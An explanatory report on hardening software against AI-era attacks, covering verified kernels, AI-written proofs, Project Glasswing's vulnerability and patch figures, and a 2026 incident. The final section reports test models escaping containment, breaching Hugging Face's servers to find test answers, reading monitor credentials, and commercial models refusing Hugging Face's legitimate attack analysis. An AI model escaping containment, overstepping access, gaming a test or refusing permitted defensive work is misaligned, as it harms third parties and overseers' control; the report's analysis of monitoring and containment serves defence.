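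At the start, the red team took six weeks to find serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in 2013 the red team could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a memory-safe language and proved that it would discard any message without valid credentials. The red team attacked it for another six weeks and failed to get in. For the next round, the researchers added an ordinary, unverified Linux system to run the camera and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight controls. They gave the red team complete control of the Linux system. The attackers wrecked the camera software in mid-flight but could not break out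 of the Linux system or disturb the flight.

In February 2017, the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot on board. The attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus that had arrived on a USB stick during maintenance. The helicopter lost some subsystems but continued safely, and the pilot never touched the controls.

Most of the software on the helicopter was unverified, and Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of the work. Klein and colleagues call the procedure a "seismic security retrofit", by analogy with reinforcing old buildings against earthquakes. Engineers first run the old system unchanged inside a virtual machine on top of seL4, which adds no security by itself. They then split it into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them, and rewrite the most critical pieces to run directly on the kernel. In effect, the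 helicopter survived because its designers assumed an attacker would take over the camera and sandboxed it.

The trials do not show that the helicopter was unbreakable. A determined state could spend much longer than six weeks on an attack, and the tests excluded faulty hardware and radio jamming. An attacker who stole valid credentials, or deceived the person holding them, could still have sent orders the helicopter would accept. But before the retrofit, the same kind of team had been able to take full control, so the improvement was large.

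### What AI has done to the price

For years, the usual objection to verification was the labour it took. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, October 2026) reports a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use. AI agents wrote most of the proof. The table compares it with earlier projects.

| Program | Lines of code verified | Lines of proof | Work |
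|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof (2009) | 7,500 | 200,000 | 11 person-years, without the tools |
| CertiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt, a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days, with AI agents |

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on nothing else, their 102 days come to about seven person-months, including the time spent building the framework. They still planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their theorem covers several processor cores and sudden power failures. Unlike seL4's proofs, it does not rule out one program leaking data to another, so the two results are not quite comparable.

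The project also weakens older advice from Fisher and colleagues that nobody should verify existing code. Their reason was that it is much easier to develop a program and its proof together. The people who wrote xv6 did not have verification in mind, yet the proof needed only minor changes to the code besides fixes for 11 bugs.

Still, a mainstream operating system is thousands of times larger than xv6, and Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take 100 times the work. Good design can reduce this. If engineers divide a specification of size n into k equal and independent parts, the effort falls from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so ten parts would cut it to a tenth. Heiser considers this very optimistic, because the parts also need specifications for how they fit together. Cheap AI labour makes larger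 proofs affordable, but it probably won't make proving a whole Linux system routine very soon.

### The gap between a specification and the world

According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. During that time, somebody could have given a valid proof that no missile would launch without the right code. The proof would not have made the missiles safer, because the specification did not require the code to be hard to guess.

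In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguished the properties people want from the specification, the specification from the code, and the code from reality. A proof connects the specification to the code. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. The best anyone can do is prove particular properties of it, as the seL4 group did for isolation.

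Safety is hardest to prove where biology or human behaviour is involved. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software and likes formal verification, objected that building a DNA synthesis machine that proves its products safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. Some researchers propose to prove safety relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how a system affects its surroundings. Hatfield-Dodds replied that someone would then have to show that the model matches the world.

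Critics have also objected that the proof supplied with a synthesis machine covers only its design. A buyer could check the proof, but somebody would still have to inspect the machine for manufacturing faults and hidden additions to find out whether it matches the design. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this danger, and mention an attack in which a tiny component hidden in a chip later opens a back door. They suggest protecting factories with the same kind of proof and designing hardware that is easier to inspect. This may help, but people would then also have to trust the inspectors and their instruments.

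Proof is much better suited to hardening a target than to certifying the AI that might attack it, because these criticisms apply more strongly to certification. Proving that a web server never gives a stranger access requires a model of the server, whereas proving that an AI's actions will never harm anything would require a model of everything the AI might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's servers.

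Advocates of formal methods have replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary machines, because they can design new ones to be verified. Many of them now also present proof as one layer of defense among several. Proof can show that code matches its specification, but an attacker can still look for mistakes in the specification, timing leaks, faulty hardware and people who can be fooled. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit 2026, Anjana Rajan warned that a system may remain unpredictable as a whole even when each component behaves exactly as its proof requires. Treating proof as one layer is more modest than the position of Tegmark and Omohundro, who call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI, and it fits the evidence from seL4 and the helicopter much better.

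Even the programs that check proofs can have flaws. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that an AI model skilled at hacking found confirmed errors in four of the five popular verification tools its author tried. Errors of this kind could let a false proof pass. One of the four tools was Rocq, which checked the xv6 proof. A mathematician is unlikely to hit such an error by accident, but an AI trying to get a false proof accepted could search for one. A second, independent checker makes it harder for a false proof to pass, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof to another system, Lean.

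### Biological defence

Defence against an engineered disease could begin with the machines and companies that make DNA to order. They can check who is buying and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. An engineer could specify that a synthesis machine will run only if a screening service has approved the order, and prove that the machine's software enforces this rule, much as the HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter would ignore unauthenticated commands. The proof would not show that the screening service recognises every dangerous sequence.

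A government could also watch for secret laboratories. Peterson and colleagues point out that a biological attack, unlike a cyberattack, requires physical work that somebody could in principle observe. But such a laboratory may be very small, and they estimate that preventing attacks this way would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. The illegal drug trade shows how much can stay hidden at present. They suggest a less oppressive alternative, automated monitors that reveal nothing to anyone until they detect something everyone has agreed on in advance. The monitors would need very secure software, and verification could help here too.

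In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, a programme he calls "d/acc". His list covers physical defence at large and microscopic scales, cybersecurity, and defences against false information. He puts much of his hope in measures that work after a disease is already spreading, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection and better vaccines. An advantage of air filters is that they work even if nobody has identified the germ or the attacker.

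No one can prove that these measures will work, but people can measure how well they do. Suppose each infected person would normally infect two others. If filters and masks prevent 60% of those infections, each person infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. If they prevent 40%, each person infects 1.2 others and the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly, which gives vaccine makers more time. An AI or a terrorist could respond by releasing the germ in many places at once, so defenders would want a generous safety margin.

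### Weapons and industrial controls

Hardening a weapon mostly means preventing unauthorized use. Tegmark and Omohundro would have secure hardware authorize each action only under exact conditions. If the hardware detected tampering, it would erase its own keys, and in some facilities it might also destroy dangerous material. They admit that this creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker who cannot steal a weapon may be able to trigger its self-destruction.

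The argument for having hardware enforce the rules is that the military personnel who now carry them out could give in to persuasion, bribery or blackmail. Hardware can prove that the required officials signed an order, but not why they signed it or whether a war has really begun. A sensible design would probably use the hardware to block unauthorised launches and leave the decision to launch with several people.

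Industrial equipment is better suited to proof, because engineers usually know which physical states are dangerous. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave the helicopter a small verified program that overrode everything else if the aircraft was about to leave a permitted area. Neither a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could get the helicopter past the boundary. A power company could similarly give a turbine a small program that shuts it down above a certain speed, regardless of the main controller's commands. Such a program is short enough to verify, and the company can leave the rest of its old software unchanged.

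The program still depends on an accurate measurement of the turbine's speed. If an attacker can falsify that measurement, the program will correctly follow its specification while the turbine breaks. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, so that one false reading stands out. Plants can also use purely mechanical protection, such as a valve that opens under pressure. Hackers can't reprogram such a valve, but it still needs testing, which maintenance workers can forget to do.

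### People

An attacker who cannot get past a login may ask an employee for the password. Training helps somewhat, but limiting the harm that one deceived person can do is more reliable. A bank can require two people to approve a large transfer, and RAND's proposed safeguards against a superintelligence also require several people to act together.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of persuading any one employee, and the chances are independent, the chance of persuading three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But the chances are often not independent. The same forged message from the chief executive could convince all three, and an employee who sees that two colleagues have already approved a request may not look closely. The employees should therefore check the request in different ways, for example by calling a phone number they already have.

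The bank's software can come with a proof that no transfer goes through without two approvals, but nobody can prove that the people giving them understand what they are approving. Similarly, digital signatures can show which organisation published a video, but not whether the video is misleading.

Public opinion is harder to protect than a bank transfer because people disagree about what counts as an attack. Buterin uses this difference to separate cybersecurity from defence against false information. Almost everyone can agree that a thief should not empty somebody's account, but voters may disagree about whether a political claim is manipulation or the truth. He prefers tools that do not give one authority the final word, such as Community Notes on the social network X, where users add corrections that appear if people with differing views find them helpful. These corrections can make a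 lie less convincing, but they may appear hours after it has spread.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and co-authors expect dangerous capabilities to spread to more and more developers, and ask how society can reduce the resulting harm. Their measures avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Much of this section has been about defence. Remedies deserve attention too, especially for targets that nobody can make secure, and some are quite old-fashioned. For example, paper ballots don't keep attackers out of a country's computers, but they allow the country to recount the votes after an attack.

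## How much of the world's software has been hardened so far?

Nobody keeps a record of which software can withstand an attack. The best public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has been giving selected organisations a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they can fix their software before attackers have similar tools. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had found about 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched about 600 of them. Companies have probably fixed many more flaws in their own products, but few publish a count. Nobody knows how many machines now run the repaired versions.

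### A head start for defenders

Until recently, finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a long time. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, an AI model first discovered an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and for most of 2025 reported discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Then Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500.

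Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic judged that it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

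Some of the early finds were old flaws. One was 27 years old and in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was 16 years old and in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have patched both flaws.

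In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

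### From a suspicion to a safer machine

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If the firm confirms it, the maintainers receive a private report, then write and release a patch. The owner of each affected machine still has to install the patch.

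For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a count for every stage except the last. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
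| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | No count | No count |

The reports had gone to 281 projects by May, according to a post on a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, they had gone to 680.

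The stages in the table are not strict subsets of one another, because some maintainers ask for reports that no outside firm has checked. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 were unchecked. Only the other 1,862 had gone through the firms, which had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Somebody had already reported some of the remaining confirmed flaws, but Anthropic also says that it and the firms know of many real flaws they have not had the capacity to report.

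Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons for the low 6% figure. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some patches released without an announcement, and the people who fix open-source software were overloaded.

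The 90 days can no longer explain why many flaws reported by 22 May have no known patch. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share could be lower if many of the May reports were duplicates or if maintainers fixed many flaws without announcing it. It could also be higher, since some of the 629 patches must be for later reports.

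### 217 fixes or 629?

The security company VulnCheck reports a much worse result in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in September.

Anthropic's dashboard gives the total of 629, while its ledger, a public list of individual findings, lists only 217 as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German review of the dispute, points out that VulnCheck calculated its low fix rate from the ledger.

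The mismatch already existed in September, when VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity noticed that the dashboard counted 421 patches and the ledger 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) wondered whether an AI had helped to compile the ledger without enough human review. In the two months in which VulnCheck saw 15 new fixes, the dashboard's count rose by 208. VulnCheck's other research also suggests that 217 is too low. It found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities, and software makers usually publish an entry only when they have a fix.

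The larger number is therefore probably closer to the truth, but it is still only 12% of the reported flaws and 1.7% of the candidates. The 12% is the fairer measure of the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The 1.7% better indicates how much safer the discoveries have made open-source software, though many candidates may turn out to be harmless or duplicates.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, mostly because Anthropic was cleaning up its list. VulnCheck also took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic sat on them, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of its own entries. If an outsider had already reported the flaw, Anthropic would mark the entry as withdrawn, and 419 entries were withdrawn for various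 reasons. The duplicates still reflect poorly on Anthropic, since they made up more than a fifth of the 7,349 ledger entries, and the 31,000 or so unchecked candidates may contain many more.

VulnCheck's worry about delay does have some support. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

The quality of the findings is also disputed. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of those its outside firms checked were real, but the firms checked only 17% of the candidates, and the figure counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. It is a reasonable measure of how often the model reports bugs that don't exist, but it poorly predicts how many useful repairs will follow.

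VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen notes that its analysis ends with an advertisement. Cornelißen also has a commercial interest, because he runs a small AI service for finding flaws. But anyone can check their arithmetic against Anthropic's pages.

### Repairs outside the public list

Glasswing's best-known figure is larger and harder to check. In May, Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks. Most of these flaws were in the partners' own products, which neither the dashboard nor the ledger covers.

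A few partners gave details. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in version 148. The Mozilla figure is the most useful because it counts fixes in a named product, and browsers usually update themselves, so the fixes should reach most users.

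Larger totals have appeared since. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a short summary of a Reuters story, gives a total of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for April to July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports repairs to Anthropic's own systems. If these numbers are even roughly right, outsiders cannot see most of the hardening that Glasswing has prompted.

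The severity ratings may be too high. The reviewers agreed with 62% of the high or critical ratings that Mythos Preview had given open-source flaws by May. Garrity later found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the partners relied on the model's own ratings, the 10,000 figure could be much too high.

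The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it weird that almost nothing had been patched. He thought there was something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

The overload of maintainers explains much of what puzzled Schneier. Anthropic also withholds details because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so that anyone can confirm, once the details are released, that they haven't been changed. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a finding afterwards, but it doesn't let anyone judge today whether the hidden findings matter. As one of Schneier's readers pointed out, he also can't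 show that Mythos is no better than its rivals without seeing the data. On attacks, at least, some outside evidence favours Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

The backlog starts before maintainers hear of a flaw. From May to November, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidate flaws a day, while the outside firms checked about 27. At that pace, the firms would need roughly three years to check the backlog, even if the models found nothing more.

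In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers reports straight from the model, without waiting in a queue. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports. That limit is sensible because the service speeds up reporting by leaving maintainers to check the reports.

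Many maintainers are volunteers who were already short of time before Glasswing. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from about nine security messages a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

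Anthropic also sent maintainers duplicate reports. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By November its count of such reports had fallen to 3,225 because it no longer counted duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports they did not need.

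Maintainers also spend time on weak reports. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, ended its cash rewards for security reports because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated ones. In May, he spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, only one of which proved to be a vulnerability, and a minor one. In November, he had 34 published reports from Anthropic to assess. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to judge.

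These results are compatible with Anthropic's 94%. An outside firm mainly checks whether the bug exists, while a maintainer also has to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the project promises to protect against that kind of attack. One project is also a small sample, and according to VulnCheck, the later reports came through OSS Scanner without any firm having checked them.

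*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot, Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of AI findings and narrowed them down to 99 private reports across six open-source projects. That is about 16 per project, which a small team can read. Cornelißen describes a similar approach, in which his service found 120 flaws in 15 projects, checked each one and reported it with evidence. The maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The two efforts suggest that the low fix rate depends a lot on how flaws are reported. But careful checking also limits how many flaws anyone can report, so neither effort shows how to deal with 38,000 flaws.

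Flaws are fixed faster when the organisation that finds them owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with an ordinary Claude model. Maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws by about the same date. Anthropic says the businesses were faster because they were repairing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. But owning the code isn't always enough. An executive at the security company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used advanced models to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

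Governments and companies are trying to add capacity. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to collect reports and speed up patching, and the software industry announced at least five joint projects within a few months. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can draft patches, but a maintainer still has to find time to read them and make sure they break nothing.

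### The race after a patch

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then more easily attack machines without the patch. This used to take skill, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving defenders less and less time before a disclosed flaw is exploited.

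Owners are often slow to install patches. In October, *Infosecurity* reported that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that vulnerabilities exploited by attackers typically take three months to patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017, one of the most damaging of the past decade, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier and that would have appeared as a success in a count like Anthropic's.

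For flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

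The case for shorter deadlines is that secrecy protects users only while attackers cannot find the flaw themselves, and the repeated reports to Linux suggest that anyone with the right tools often can. A firm date may also lead maintainers to prioritize a patch. But most of the flaws from May apparently had no patch after five months. If maintainers do not speed up, the new policy will make many flaws public while attackers can still exploit them. Even after a patch is released, 30 days is much shorter than the three months that Moody's found. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and the policy's effect depends heavily on whether it does.

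Some machines, such as industrial equipment that nobody can switch off, may never be patched. Anthropic's advice for network defenders includes measures that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. For old industrial equipment, these are often more realistic than fixing the code. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to send engineers and AI models to the defenders of power, water and transport systems, and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattack enough.

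### How much harder is an attack now?

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the discoveries matter little to attackers. But if defenders find a flaw first and users install the patch, nobody will exploit it, so the number would also be low if the project were succeeding.

The number of patches is not much easier to interpret. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and a certain attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will find at least one with probability

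1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%.

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one and getting in. Fixing half of the flaws lowers this only to 92%, while fixing 90 of them lowers it to 40%. A better attacker with a 30% chance of finding each flaw would still have a 97% chance of getting in through the remaining ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why thousands of repairs might make little difference at first, and why software that keeps out today's criminals may not keep out next year's AI.

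Working out how much protection the repairs provide requires knowing how many flaws are left. The overlap between separate searches gives a rough estimate. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 200 in total, and 60 are still unknown to both teams.

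By this reasoning, the duplicate reports that annoy Torvalds could be good news, because they suggest that the number of flaws current tools can find is limited. But the researchers sending them use the same AI tools, which probably miss the same flaws, so the number left looks smaller than it is. A stronger model could start finding flaws that all of these tools miss.

Programmers also keep adding code. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Anthropic introduced the standard only in November 2024. Software makers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of the dozens they had reported privately had not yet been fixed.

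Patch counts also leave out some of the strongest hardening. Engineers who isolate a controller behind a verified kernel, or rewrite a program in a memory-safe language, may remove hundreds of flaws that nobody lists. The red team's attacks on the DARPA helicopter measured resistance more directly, because the attackers tried to take control before and after the retrofit. An operator could run the same test on a copy of a substation's control system, and repeat it whenever a stronger model came out.

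## What happened when AI models got out of their test environments in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack and had switched off some of their safeguards. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Within a few days, they had got through both containment at OpenAI and hardening at Hugging Face.

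### What the models reached

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Most of the models' roughly 17,600 actions failed, but some succeeded. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran code on 41 production servers, the machines behind Hugging Face's live service. They took complete control of at least one, obtained credentials (passwords and digital keys) and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had also reached a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company was still assessing whether any customer data was affected. Some of the models also copied private test data into a public dataset,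 according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The worst outcome for everyone else would have been tampering with what Hugging Face publishes, because users run the models and software they download on their own machines. Hugging Face said it had checked its published software and found it clean, and had found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models and datasets. The second assurance is weaker because it depends on what the company's logs recorded.

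OpenAI (2026) reported that the models also used four accounts on other services, and that in two of them they only read the contents. Early reports suggested that the models had hacked Modal Labs, a cloud company, but Hugging Face corrected this, saying they had got into an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers. Inside OpenAI, the models read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems, but OpenAI says that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

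The models were only looking for test answers, which probably limited the damage more than any barrier did. With that much access, they could almost certainly have done far worse. Forlini reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, pointed out that the models ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. A saboteur with the same access would have had no reason to stop at simulations.

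Hugging Face's staff also limited the damage, because they detected and stopped the activity before OpenAI contacted them. In Carlsmith's terms, the company's guards succeeded, though somewhat late, after its bars had failed. The models had spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that serious warnings reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

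### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later resumes the tests |
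| 9–13 July | The models attack outside systems, including Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts the investigation that leads to the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found the intruder with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real attacks from its many daily warnings. The company reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

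OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for the activity inside OpenAI, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

An outside defender can catch things that a developer misses. It has no stake in finishing the developer's test and no reason to assume that strange activity is part of one. The developer's AI would also find it harder to interfere with an outside defender's monitoring. Inside OpenAI, the models read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Even if the models never used them, a monitor is less trustworthy when the AI it watches can log into it.

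Hugging Face could protect only itself. From 13 to 19 July, the models went back to attacking OpenAI's internal network, and nobody at Hugging Face could have switched them off or known whom to call.

Many potential victims would also be less likely to notice. At the end of July, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. The security systems of PyPI, a public library of software, automatically removed a malicious package that a Claude model had uploaded, but the package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. Outside defenders are therefore a useful extra check, but a developer that relied on them would miss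 some of its own incidents.

People inside OpenAI missed warnings mostly because they did not understand what they had already seen. OpenAI says that nobody had yet grasped what the unauthorised internet access meant for containment. The leaders of the July response also did not know how much the models were communicating with one another. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, and used the word "should" in a statement published the same day.

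### Would isolation and monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI mainly concluded that it needed stronger containment. It promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on access to the internet and model weights, and much more monitoring. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its latest models. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

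The events of July give little reason for confidence in isolation alone. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and after the July outage it rebuilt the system that the models had misused. It finished the rebuild on 8 July, and the models were back on the internet the same day. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet. That addresses the weakness that mattered here, but whether the controls work will depend on how many other weaknesses the models could combine.

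The evidence for monitoring is better. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not turned those monitors on for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after the breach and using its August system, so it may overstate how well the monitors would have worked in July.

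Staff also have to stop the test when they receive an alert, and in June they did not. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may do more good than the extra monitoring, because staff who are unsure are now expected to pause. If false alarms are common, the rule will interrupt a lot of work, and staff will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on this defence.

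### Would wider access to AI have been enough?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead argued that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

His company's experience supports part of this. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Forlini reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it says would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in those records also stayed inside the company.

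This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will work for them in an emergency, but weaker evidence that the model has to be open to everyone. A developer could approve defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Hugging Face recommended having a suitable model ready before an incident, and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

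Access also helps only organisations that can use it. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and security staff. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation, with a smaller model, could do anything similar. The organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know about the break-ins, so a model for analysing attacks would have helped them only if it had already been monitoring their systems.

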